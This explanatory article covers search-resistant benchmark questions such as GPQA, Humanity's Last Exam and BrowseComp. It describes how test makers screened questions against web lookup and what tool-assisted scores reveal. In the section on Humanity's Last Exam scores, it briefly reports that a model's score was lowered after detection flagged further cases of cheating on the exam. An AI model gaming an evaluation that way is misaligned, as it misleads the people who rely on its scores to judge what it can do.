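# Search-Resistant Questions and AI Models That Can Browse and Run Code

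## What is a search-resistant question, and whom was it meant to stop?

A search-resistant question is a test question whose answer a searcher can't look up within a stated limit, such as five queries or half an hour on the web. Test builders write such questions so that AI language models can't earn marks by simple retrieval. Well-known collections include GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and BrowseComp, which asks about obscure facts scattered over the web. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked contributors for "non-searchable" questions and gathered 2,500 more from over a hundred academic subjects.

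BrowseComp was designed from the start to test models that can browse the web. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam appeared when models usually answered from memory. Models now search the web, open papers and run programs while they work on the same questions.

### How a computer marks the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that stand in for a "phenomenon", the ability the researcher wants to measure. Its example is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the key.

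These tests appeal largely because no human has to mark them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes them as a common measurement tool that is useful when time, expertise or resources are short but cannot serve every evaluation purpose.

For multiple-choice questions, a script picks the chosen letter out of the model's reply. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early reading, uses six text patterns to catch the usual ways of stating a letter. A reply that fits none of them goes to a second language model, and if that fails too, the benchmark leaves the item out of the score. Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often pick the right option on popular benchmarks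 without seeing the question.

Grading a short answer means comparing it with an answer key. The oldest method is exact matching, which Bean and colleagues found in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used a common version that puts both answers in lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings match. They then reviewed by hand 150 answers that this method had marked wrong. Twenty differed from the key only in phrasing ("April 15" against "April 15th"), another 20 belonged to questions whose key left out valid answers, 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context, and the remaining 93 were plainly wrong.

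Many newer tests therefore use a language model, known as a judge, to make the comparison. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam receives the question, the response and the correct answer, with instructions to decide only whether the two answers match and not to solve the problem itself. None of these methods checks how the model arrived at its answer, so a model that found the fact on a web page gets the same mark as one that answered from memory.

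### Closed-book and tool-assisted answering

In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question, without search, documents or code. Roberts and colleagues compared this to a student who must study everything before the exam, and compared a system that can consult a library to a student taking an open-book exam. A closed-book test draws on stored knowledge, which researchers also call parametric or intrinsic knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) defines it as information encoded in the model before any retrieval.

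Even early models could answer many questions without looking anything up. Roberts and colleagues trained several sizes of one model, T5, to answer quiz questions this way. On the TriviaQA test, the score rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. On another test, WebQuestions, their best model scored 42.8%, slightly above the 42.4% of the best system in their comparison that looked things up.

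In tool-assisted answering, the model can search the web, open pages, run code, or use a specified combination of these. An evaluator can run the same questions with and without tools. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark, runs 43 problems both closed-book and with retrieval and symbolic-computation tools.

Whether a test is closed-book depends on how someone runs it, since the wording of a question can't stop a model from browsing. The term can therefore mislead when applied to the questions themselves. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025) uses it this way, describing the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as "closed-book" challenges because their answers aren't directly available online.

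### One turn of a searching agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To search, it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that carries out the model's requests and passes back the results. Most searching agents follow a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out. Suppose the question is in what year the architect of a certain town hall died:

1. **Reason.** The model writes a note to itself: it needs the architect's name before it can look for a date.
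2. **Query.** It issues a search request with the name of the town hall and the word "architect". The scaffold sends this to a search engine.
3. **Read.** Back comes a ranked list of links with short previews. The model asks for one of the pages, and the scaffold adds the page's text to what the model has in front of it.
4. **Reason again.** The page gives a name. The model notes this, sees that it still lacks a date, and writes the next query.

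The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the scaffold's step limit. The 2022 version had primitive tools. A search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, and a "lookup" command found the next sentence containing a given string. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failures on one question set and found that 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

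Current tools cover the open web, but the model still sees only a small part of it at a time. In the search tasks that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, a preview averages about 200 characters, and an opened page is cut off at 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To reach something further down, the model has to search within the page. Systems that plan and run many such steps, then combine what they find, are called deep research agents.

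A code sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run programs it writes. The model can use these programs to solve equations, count cases or simulate a process, but also to search. *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a library with which an agent writes a short program that runs a batch of searches, merges the ranked results, removes duplicates, saves the full pages and returns only selected passages to the model. In one recorded run, an agent had to collect six monthly labor statistics for four US states over six months, 144 figures in all. It fetched the government data series in batches, and its program sorted them into a table. An agent limited to one search or page at a time would have had to read far more text to produce the same table.

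### Four reasons why looking up fails

Some questions are easy to look up just because of their wording. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating retrieval tests, rejects a question if it reuses the distinctive wording of its source, since a keyword search will then find the right page even for someone who doesn't understand it. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) warns question writers against unique identifiers, such as a book's ISBN, for a similar reason. Once careful rewording has removed these shortcuts, four different obstacles to search remain, and the same tools don't overcome all of them.

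**The answer must be derived.** *How many whole numbers below ten million are multiples of 13 and have digits that add up to 31?* Very likely no web page gives the number, so the question stops a person who relies on a browser. A model that can run code can compute the answer in seconds with a program of a few lines.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 harder, research-level problems in theoretical physics whose solutions, as far as its authors knew, were not public. One problem is to calculate a quantity from black hole physics in a four-dimensional spacetime; an existing paper treats the five-dimensional case. The expected route is to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a script that solves them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations are badly behaved. This took one of that paper's authors about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra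 solved 98% of the problems with web search and local tools, and 92% without internet access, so an answer that cannot be looked up need not be hard to obtain.

A solver may not even need to derive the answer if the range of possible answers is small. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that several of its questions turned out to be rather easy to guess. Its contributors wrote questions that build on existing research but go beyond what fits in a paper.

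**The answer is in print, but only an expert would recognise it.** *Every blood sample from one clinic shows high potassium and low calcium, though the patients are well. What is the clinic doing wrong?* A layperson who searches for those two results will find many pages about kidney disease. A clinical laboratory worker will suspect that an additive from the wrong collection tube (potassium EDTA, which keeps blood from clotting) has contaminated the samples. Laboratory handbooks cover this, but a layperson who doesn't think to question the readings has no good query to type and no way to tell the right page from the wrong ones.

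GPQA relies on this gap. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, with over half an hour of web access on average, while experts scored 65%. Experts can miss things in this way too. When Phan and colleagues had specialists re-examine their questions, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer and that the others had not thought of.

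**The answer to a search-resistant question is public but very hard to find.** An example is *Which lighthouse keeper's daughter, born in the decade when her town's cannery burned down, later taught music at a school named after a botanist?* Expertise would not help much. None of the clues is a name, each one fits a great many pages, and the page that mentions the music teacher may not mention lighthouses.

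BrowseComp tests questions of this kind. According to *FALCA* (2026), matching the words of such a question against web pages doesn't lead to the answer. The searcher has to keep rephrasing queries, combine evidence from several pages and reject candidates that meet only some of the conditions. Checking a proposed answer, by contrast, is quick. The obstacle is mostly the amount of work, which is what a program that doesn't tire can most easily supply. It can still be a serious obstacle. The best system tested scored 31.68% on *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which spreads its clues over 13 languages and over videos, maps, scanned documents and other media.

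Some questions resist search because their answers have not been published. For example, the answer to *"When our laboratory grew these crystals from two different solvents last spring, which solvent left them cloudy?"* is recorded in a notebook. Humanity's Last Exam deliberately includes questions based on contributors' hands-on experiments, to test knowledge beyond what the internet has indexed.

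Keeping an answer unpublished doesn't fully protect it, because a searcher can still find reports of similar work and infer the likely result. Outside reviewers also struggle to check such an answer, for the same reason that models struggle to find it. Some unpublished answers can also be derived. A capable solver could reconstruct the unpublished physics answers that Chandra and colleagues collected, unlike a bare observation in somebody's notebook.

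### Resistant to whom?

Whether a question is search-resistant therefore depends on the searcher's skill, tools and time, so the label is incomplete without a description of the searcher.

The test makers had particular searchers in mind. For GPQA, it was someone clever from outside the field with about half an hour on the web. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers had to confirm that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and they made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. *LiveBrowseComp* gave each question to three people and dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. These are sensible checks, but passing one shows only that a question stops that kind of searcher.

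So a question can lose its resistance without changing, for example because the searcher improves. BrowseComp's questions were chosen partly because people could not solve them within ten minutes. Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent on 169 of them, excluding questions where either version of the agent came across the benchmark's own answers. With its ordinary web search, the agent answered 82% correctly in an average of just under eight minutes. With the researchers' search library, it answered 85% correctly in about five and a half.

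*LiveBrowseComp* points out that a fixed set of questions also gets easier, even with every tool switched off, because newer models absorb more and more of the knowledge it requires. Solutions can also be published later, as happened with one of the 50 physics problems after Chandra and colleagues had finished their experiments.

Search resistance bears on construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, which is an abstract ability that the evaluator has to infer. It takes an argument to get from a criterion, such as the share of GPQA questions a model gets right, to a construct, such as scientific expertise. For GPQA, a large part of that argument was that if a clever outsider can't find the answer in half an hour on the web, someone who answers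 correctly probably knows the subject. That inference is reasonable for a closed-book model, but it needs a new defense when the same model has a browser and a sandbox, because nobody tested the questions against such a model when they were written.

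## How did test makers check that a question could not be looked up?

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam tested whether their questions could be looked up, but not with the kind of agent that answers them today. For GPQA, skilled people from outside the field tried to find the answers with a web browser. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors tried their draft questions on models without a browser, and human reviewers judged whether the answers looked easy to find. The organisers used models with search only after releasing the test.

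### GPQA: half an hour with a browser

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They intended it partly for research on scalable oversight, which asks how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such research needs questions on which a bright person with web access can't simply check the AI's answer, which is probably why Rein and colleagues tried their questions on people.

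The procedure had three steps:

1. An expert writes a question in their own field.
2. Two more experts, who hold a PhD in the field or are working towards one, answer it independently.
3. Several skilled people from other fields try the same question. They have an incentive to get it right and may use the web as they like.

Against the 25% that blind guessing would give, the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, despite their half-hour or so on the web.

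Experts scored only 65%, but this need not mean that many answer keys are wrong. Rein and colleagues attributed many of the errors to the difficulty of the questions rather than to disagreement about the answers, and a conservative allowance for such mistakes raised the score to 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes the 74% as the score after excluding questions that experts later found flawed. That would mean some of the questions were unsound, but Rein and colleagues' own wording supports the explanation that the experts made mistakes.

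Lucky guesses account for a good deal of the non-experts' 34%. Suppose a person either finds the right answer or picks one of the four options blindly. If *k* is the share of questions on which they find it, their score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% then gives a *k* of 12%, and the experts' 65% gives 53%. This estimate is crude, and 12% is if anything too high, because someone who can rule out two options guesses better than blindly. On this estimate, clever non-experts with half an hour on the web found the answer to about one question in eight. Because all of them had a browser, nobody can tell how many of those answers they would have known without it.

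"Google-proof" describes the set as a whole, and some of the 448 questions could be answered by searching. Rein and colleagues also selected a stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, made up of 198 questions on which the experts agreed with the answer key and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. The human trial was a noisy filter for these questions because only a handful of people tried each one. If any one searcher has a 40% chance of answering a question, at least two out of three searchers will fail about 65% of the time, and the question will look Google-proof.

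Evaluators now usually run the Diamond version, but they often attach the wrong human scores to it. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of model results from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on Diamond's 198 questions, but those figures are for the full GPQA set. Rein and colleagues give about 81% for experts on Diamond, but the experts' own answers helped decide which questions were included, which inflates the figure. OpenAI gave a fairer figure when it announced its model o1 in September 2024. It had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. Artificial Analysis puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, well above both expert scores for Diamond. *RIP classic benchmarks*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too high for the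 test to tell them apart.

The human trial says little about models, even those of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, with worked examples in its prompt, so it already did slightly better than people who had a browser. A model that knows the subject doesn't face the outsider's main difficulty, which is not knowing what to type or which page to believe. (Current models score about the same on GPQA with search as without it.)

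Other test makers have since used the label "Google-Proof" for much weaker checks. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which builds questions from recent news, uses it for questions whose answers aren't common knowledge and are hard to find with a single Google search of the question's terms. By comparison, a GPQA non-expert could have run dozens of searches in the time allowed.

### Humanity's Last Exam: a filter with no browser

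The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised Humanity's Last Exam. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to supply the answer and a detailed solution. Questions had to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and "non-searchable", which the organisers said meant that they could not be answered by memorisation or "simple retrieval methods".

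Several models tried each question before a person reviewed it. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the organisers' paper published in the journal *Nature*, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. About 6,000 became candidates, and 2,500 ended up in the public set, with others kept in a private set. The drop from 70,000 to 13,000 probably overstates how many questions failed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers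 encouraged the question's writer to change it, for example by adding answer choices, and each new try presumably counted as another attempt.

None of these models could search, so the filter tested whether a question was beyond what they remembered and could work out. It could not detect whether the answer was on a web page. It may even have favoured questions that are easy to look up. A closed-book model can fail because the reasoning is too hard or because it did not retain an obscure fact from training. In the second case, a search engine could supply the missing fact. Questions on "highly specific topics", including trivia and local customs, were welcome under the guidelines.

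One sample question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The answer is a single number that an anatomist has presumably published. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, according to the latest research on one tradition of Hebrew pronunciation, and names four scholars who work on it. A closed-book model has to remember what they concluded, but a model with a browser can search for their names. It would still have to apply the research to the verse, so the question isn't a plain lookup. But most of the difficulty for a closed-book model may be recalling literature that an agent could open and read.

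The filter was also noisy. Written-answer questions were included only if o1 and the other screening models got them wrong, yet o1 still scored 8.0% on the finished test. The organisers attributed such scores to randomness, since a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time, and some multiple-choice questions can be guessed.

### What the reviewers counted as searchable

The remaining questions went to reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale AI recruited through its Outlier platform. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a common rubric and suggested to its author how to improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose the questions for the final set.

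The rubric gave a score of zero to any question whose answer a reviewer could find online, which meant finding it with a simple search. A question could still qualify if its answer appeared in a research paper or a book, provided that a quick query didn't bring it up. Ruling out everything in print would have left the organisers with new derivations and unpublished results, and outsiders find unpublished results hard to check. But the rule protects a question only as long as reading papers is slow. A program that opens every paper on the subject and searches each one can find a number in a table on the fourteenth page that a reviewer with a few minutes to spare would miss.

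The models used to filter questions had no calculator and couldn't run code, so reviewers also had to mark down questions that were hard only because the solver lacked these tools. The digit-sum puzzle about multiples of 13, for example, is a very weak test of expertise.

This part of the check relied on reviewers' judgment, though. Phan and colleagues do not report testing the questions on a model with a code sandbox, and it isn't always obvious which problems a short program could solve. A combinatorics question may seem to need a clever argument when a brute-force count of a few million cases would answer it. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, so reviewers could have misjudged many questions this way, but the number is unknown.

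The reviewers' job was to check whether a question met the guidelines. The organisers didn't expect them to verify every step of a specialist's solution, and this also mattered for search.

### The search audit of 2025

The test had 3,000 questions when Phan and colleagues first described it. The organisers cut it to 2,700 and then, in an update dated April 3, 2025, to the final 2,500. By then they had run the only check in which a machine searched for the answers.

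Phan and colleagues called a question "potentially searchable" if a model with search tools answered it correctly and a model without search got it wrong. People then reviewed each flagged question and removed it if they could easily find the answer with a web search. The models with search were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar. For the GPT-4o models, this was close to testing the same model with and without search. Phan and colleagues don't name the model without search that they compared with Sonar, so some questions could have been flagged because of other differences between the two models.

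There are four possible outcomes, and only one of them led to a closer look:

| Without search | With search | Possible explanations | What the auditors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The search found the answer, or the model guessed well the second time | Checked the question by hand |
| Wrong | Wrong | The answer is hard to find, the model searched badly, or the answer key is wrong | Kept it |
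| Right | Right | The model knew the answer or worked it out | Kept it |
| Right | Wrong | A lucky guess, or a misleading web page | Kept it |

The comparison would have flagged many questions by luck alone. About a quarter of the exam is multiple-choice, with at least five options per question. A model that guesses blindly among five options on both runs will be wrong without search and right with it 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). The auditors therefore couldn't delete every flagged question and needed the manual step.

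But in the manual step, the auditors removed only questions whose answers were easy to find. If a search model had found an answer after several queries, and the auditor thought this took real effort, the question stayed. So the final test can include questions that a search model from early 2025 had already answered using the web.

The "wrong, wrong" outcome is a bigger gap. When Sonar failed a question, the answer may have been impossible to find by searching, or a better searcher may have found it with its next query. The comparison can't distinguish these cases, so both count as resistant. Running the search models several times would have caught some of the questions with findable answers. Phan and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, and o1's 8.0% shows how misleading a single failure can be.

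They do report that models performed about as well on the final version as on the previous one. This is not good evidence that few answers had been searchable, because the *Nature* version's table of scores lists no model with search. Every suspect question was one that a model without search had got wrong, so removing those questions could hardly lower the scores of such models. On 2,700 questions, o1's 8.0% would be 216 right answers. If 200 questions that it got wrong were removed, the same 216 answers would make 8.6% of the remaining 2,500, a change well within the margin of error of 1.1 points. The removal could have lowered the scores of models that could search, so before-and-after scores for those models would have been much more informative.

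The number of questions the audit removed is also unknown. The same update removed questions with errors reported by the public and added some replacements from a backup pool, so the number of searchable questions can't be calculated from the net loss of 200.

### When someone searched for longer

All of these checks relied on fairly short searches. GPQA's non-experts had about half an hour, the exam's reviewers made a simple search, and the audit used search models from early 2025. The organisers rightly claim only that internet retrieval cannot "quickly" answer the questions. None of the checks tested an agent that reads hundreds of papers for one question, and they give little reason to think such an agent would fail.

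FutureHouse, an outside company that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, ran the closest thing to such a trial a few months after the audit. With a team of experts, it reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, published in July 2025, it reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answer key on 29% (±3.7 points) of them. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for contributors, whose questions had to defeat several strong models to be eligible for a prize. Models very reliably fail a question when its answer key is wrong.

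The organisers disputed the size of the problem. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, in which several experts checked each question and disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. That is close to FutureHouse's figure, and the organisers argue that the one-reviewer rule is also close to FutureHouse's method. For the full public set, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on two samples of 200 questions that students from leading US universities worked through.

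Many of these questions had relevant papers, which matters more for search resistance than the exact rate. The exam's rules allowed such questions, and an agent that reads widely will find the papers. They may give it the answer to a sound question, but if the answer key is wrong, they will lead it to an answer that the grader marks as an error.

Questions with wrong answer keys also pass every check that the exam used. The models in the filter fail such a question, as the filter requires. A reviewer's quick search doesn't turn up the answer in the key, because no paper supports it. In the audit, a search model that answers correctly from the right paper is marked wrong, so the question isn't flagged as searchable. It stays in the test and appears as resistant to search as the best questions there.

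Some newer tests use much stronger search tools to check draft questions. For *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians gave about 20 research questions to Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and dropped any question that turned out to have an earlier answer they hadn't known about.

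## How much do scores change when a model can search and run code?

On Humanity's Last Exam, leading models of 2026 scored 4 to 13 percentage points higher with search and code than without them. The effect varies more on other tests. Code alone doubled one model's score on a chart-reading test, while web search lowered several models' scores on finance and legal questions.

Measuring the effect of tools requires running the same model on the same questions with and without them, while keeping everything else the same. Most published comparisons only come close to this, because the two runs often also differ in budget.

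### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 56.8% on the exam by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. The card also gives both scores for three other models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 added three more pairs of scores in September.

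| Model | Reported | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
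| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

The last column divides each model's gain by the share of questions it missed without tools, because a model that already answers 90% of the questions can't gain 13 points. Mythos Preview missed 43.2% of the exam without tools and gained 7.9 points with them, or about 198 of the 2,500 questions. That gain is 18% of what it had missed (7.9 ÷ 43.2).

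The figure for Opus 4.6 was originally 53.1%. Anthropic (2026) lowered it to 53.0% after a better detection method flagged three more cases of cheating. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from their developers' own reports or from public leaderboards, so those models probably had different search tools and budgets. Comparing the two scores within a row is therefore safer than comparing the gains of different companies' models.

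Among Anthropic's models, the gain from tools has shrunk from 13.0 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1, about seven months later. A better model misses fewer questions to begin with, but the gain as a share of missed questions (last column) also fell, from 22% to 10%. One likely reason is that newer models can answer without tools many of the questions that older models had to look up.

Wrong answer keys may also explain part of the decline, since tools can't help a model score on those questions. The organisers estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the keys. If all of those keys are wrong and a model misses every one of those questions, Opus 4.6 had about 45 points left to gain from tools and gained 29% of them, while Fable 5.1 had about 24 left and gained 17%. The decline is smaller on this assumption but doesn't disappear.

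The tools changed as well. Fable 5.1 had a smaller text budget than Mythos Preview, and it could open only web addresses that had appeared in its searches or on pages it had read. These limits may have made it miss some answers, so the small gain of 4.1 points isn't good evidence that search has stopped being useful on this exam.

Tools also narrow the gap between models. Fable 5.1 beat Mythos Preview by 4.1 points without tools but by only 0.3 with them, so the two look about equal to someone who sees only the tool-assisted scores.

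The gain is much larger than any of these on BrowseComp, whose questions were written for models that browse. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search and code, and 24.0% without. The run without tools also had extended reasoning turned off, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Even with a generous allowance for that, the gap would be several times the size of the one on Humanity's Last Exam.

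### Scores that look like pairs

In February 2025 OpenAI announced deep research, an agent that browses the web and runs code, and reported that it scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 13% without tools. The difference of about 13 points combines the effects of tools, a larger model, extra training and a different set of questions. Deep research ran on a version of o3, which is larger than o3-mini, and OpenAI had trained that version further for browsing and data analysis. Because o3-mini could not read images, its score covered only the questions without them.

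The pairs from 2026 show how misleading it can be to compare one model's score without tools to another's score with them. If Anthropic had published only the scores of Opus 4.6 without tools (40.0%) and Mythos Preview with tools (64.7%), the gap would have been 24.7 points. Of those, 16.8 come from switching models while keeping tools off, and 7.9 come from adding tools to the newer model. Mythos Preview without tools scored higher than Opus 4.6 with them.

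Public rankings make this kind of mistake easy. Zoom set up its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because the official leaderboard and many others focus on models without tools, and because scores on the full exam are often mixed with scores on the text-only subset.

The launch tables for the newest models give scores with tools but not without them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists exam scores "with tools" of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same 57.2%, also with tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a ranking of 16 models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot at 70.0%. That score comes from Moonshot's launch table, and the ranking lists both the scaffold and the evaluator as "Not recorded".

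These scores have no matching scores without tools, so they can't show what the tools contributed. On Anthropic's November page, Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 8.6 points, about twice what Fable 5.1 gained from having tools. The page lists Fable 5.1 at 65.6%, up from 65.0% in September. The newer model may know more, reason better or search better, and a score without tools would help separate better searching from the other two. GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% is even harder to interpret, because it is lower than the 60.9% that Fable 5.1 reached without tools, yet Astra solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems.

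### What a net gain hides

Even a clean pair of scores gives only the net effect of tools. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions and a model that gets 440 right without tools and 520 right with them. Its answers might divide like this:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong without tools | 120 | 440 |

With tools, the score rises from 44% to 52%, a net gain of 8 points. The model got 120 questions right only with tools (a gross gain of 12 points) and 40 right only without them (a gross loss of 4 points). The net gain would also be 8 points if the model had gained 80 questions and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 220, though few people would want to rely on a model that lost 220.

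Tools can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. It may abandon a correct answer because a web page contradicts it, or use up its budget on reading and have too little left to work out the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model can also lose a point when a search corrects an error it shared with the answer key.

Some answers would also change from one run to the next even without tools. Suppose the 1,000 questions include 100 that the model gets right half the time, whatever tools it has. Two runs will disagree on about 50 of these, with about 25 right only in the first run and 25 right only in the second. After subtracting these from the table, tools account for about 95 of the 120 wins and 15 of the 40 losses. An evaluator can estimate this variation by running the closed-book test twice and counting how many answers switch between right and wrong.

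The split also determines how precise the net gain is. When both runs use the same questions, the standard error of the difference, counted in questions, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)

where *b* is the number of wins, *c* the number of losses and *n* the number of questions. With 120 wins and 40 losses out of 1,000, this comes to 12.4 questions, or 1.2 percentage points, so the true gain very likely lies between about 5.5 and 10.5 points. A reader who has only the two totals, 44% and 52%, must treat the runs as unrelated samples and gets a standard error of 2.2 points. Publishing the question-by-question results would nearly halve the uncertainty at no extra cost.

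The losses also matter in practice, because a model could avoid them by using its tools more selectively. In the invented test, the model gets 560 questions right in at least one of the two runs. If it always switched correctly between answering from memory and using tools, it could score 56%, 4 points more than with tools throughout. Developers publish only total scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so Mythos Preview's net gain of about 198 questions could be 198 wins and no losses, or 298 wins and 100 losses.

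### When search lowers the score

On some tests, the losses from using these tools outweigh the gains. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions from finance and legal professionals, who based them on their own work and on what clients ask them. The answers are open-ended advice with no single answer key, so an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, which add points for what a good answer should contain and subtract points for faults. Another model, o4-mini, checks which criteria an answer meets. A perfect answer scores 1.

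The questions are meant to be solvable by reasoning alone. To see whether tools would help anyway, Akyürek and colleagues took the hardest 300 finance questions and 250 legal questions and gave them to five models, with web search switched off and on:

| Model | Finance, search off | Finance, search on | Change | Legal, search off | Legal, search on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.266 | 0.207 | −0.059 | 0.297 | 0.255 | −0.042 |
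| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.323 | 0.290 | −0.033 | 0.294 | 0.281 | −0.013 |
| GPT-5 | 0.394 | 0.382 | −0.012 | 0.377 | 0.383 | +0.006 |
| o3 | 0.336 | 0.347 | +0.011 | 0.352 | 0.398 | +0.046 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.333 | +0.019 | 0.325 | 0.374 | +0.049 |

With search, scores rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five. Gemini 2.5 Pro's finance score fell by more than a fifth, while Grok 4 Fast's legal score rose by about 15%. On average, scores fell by 0.015 in finance and rose by 0.009 in law. The ranking of the models also changed, with o3 replacing GPT-5 as the top scorer in law.

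Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying too much on outside sources instead of giving one coherent answer to the client's problem. This is plausible for a test where advice is graded on completeness and organisation. The same habit would not lower scores on a short-answer exam, since a model can write a rambling summary of its sources and still end with the right number. So a loss on PRBench need not mean that the searches turned up false information.

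Each of these scores comes from a single run, which makes the small changes hard to interpret. GPT-5's −0.012 and +0.006 could easily be noise. Gemini's two losses and the legal gains for o3 and Grok are more convincing because they are larger and because each of these models moved in the same direction in both fields.

Search can also make short numerical answers worse. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They drew the questions from a personality survey, a US health survey, health statistics by country, and job-market data from Glassdoor. They calculated the true values from the raw data and chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources.

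In a preliminary experiment with 25 questions per dataset, four models could run up to five searches per question and decided for themselves when to search. Their estimates were significantly less accurate with search than without it (p = 0.009), and search won only 39.8% of the comparisons. Results rarely separate the gains from the losses, but this win rate shows that search helped on about two questions in five, even though its net effect was harmful.

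With search, the median error rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. Only GPT-5.2 improved. Its median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, and search gave the better estimate on about 21 of the 32 questions compared, but a difference of that size could well be chance. By subject, search gave the better estimate in 47% of comparisons on the country health data, 44% on the job data, 38% on personality and 25% on the US health survey.

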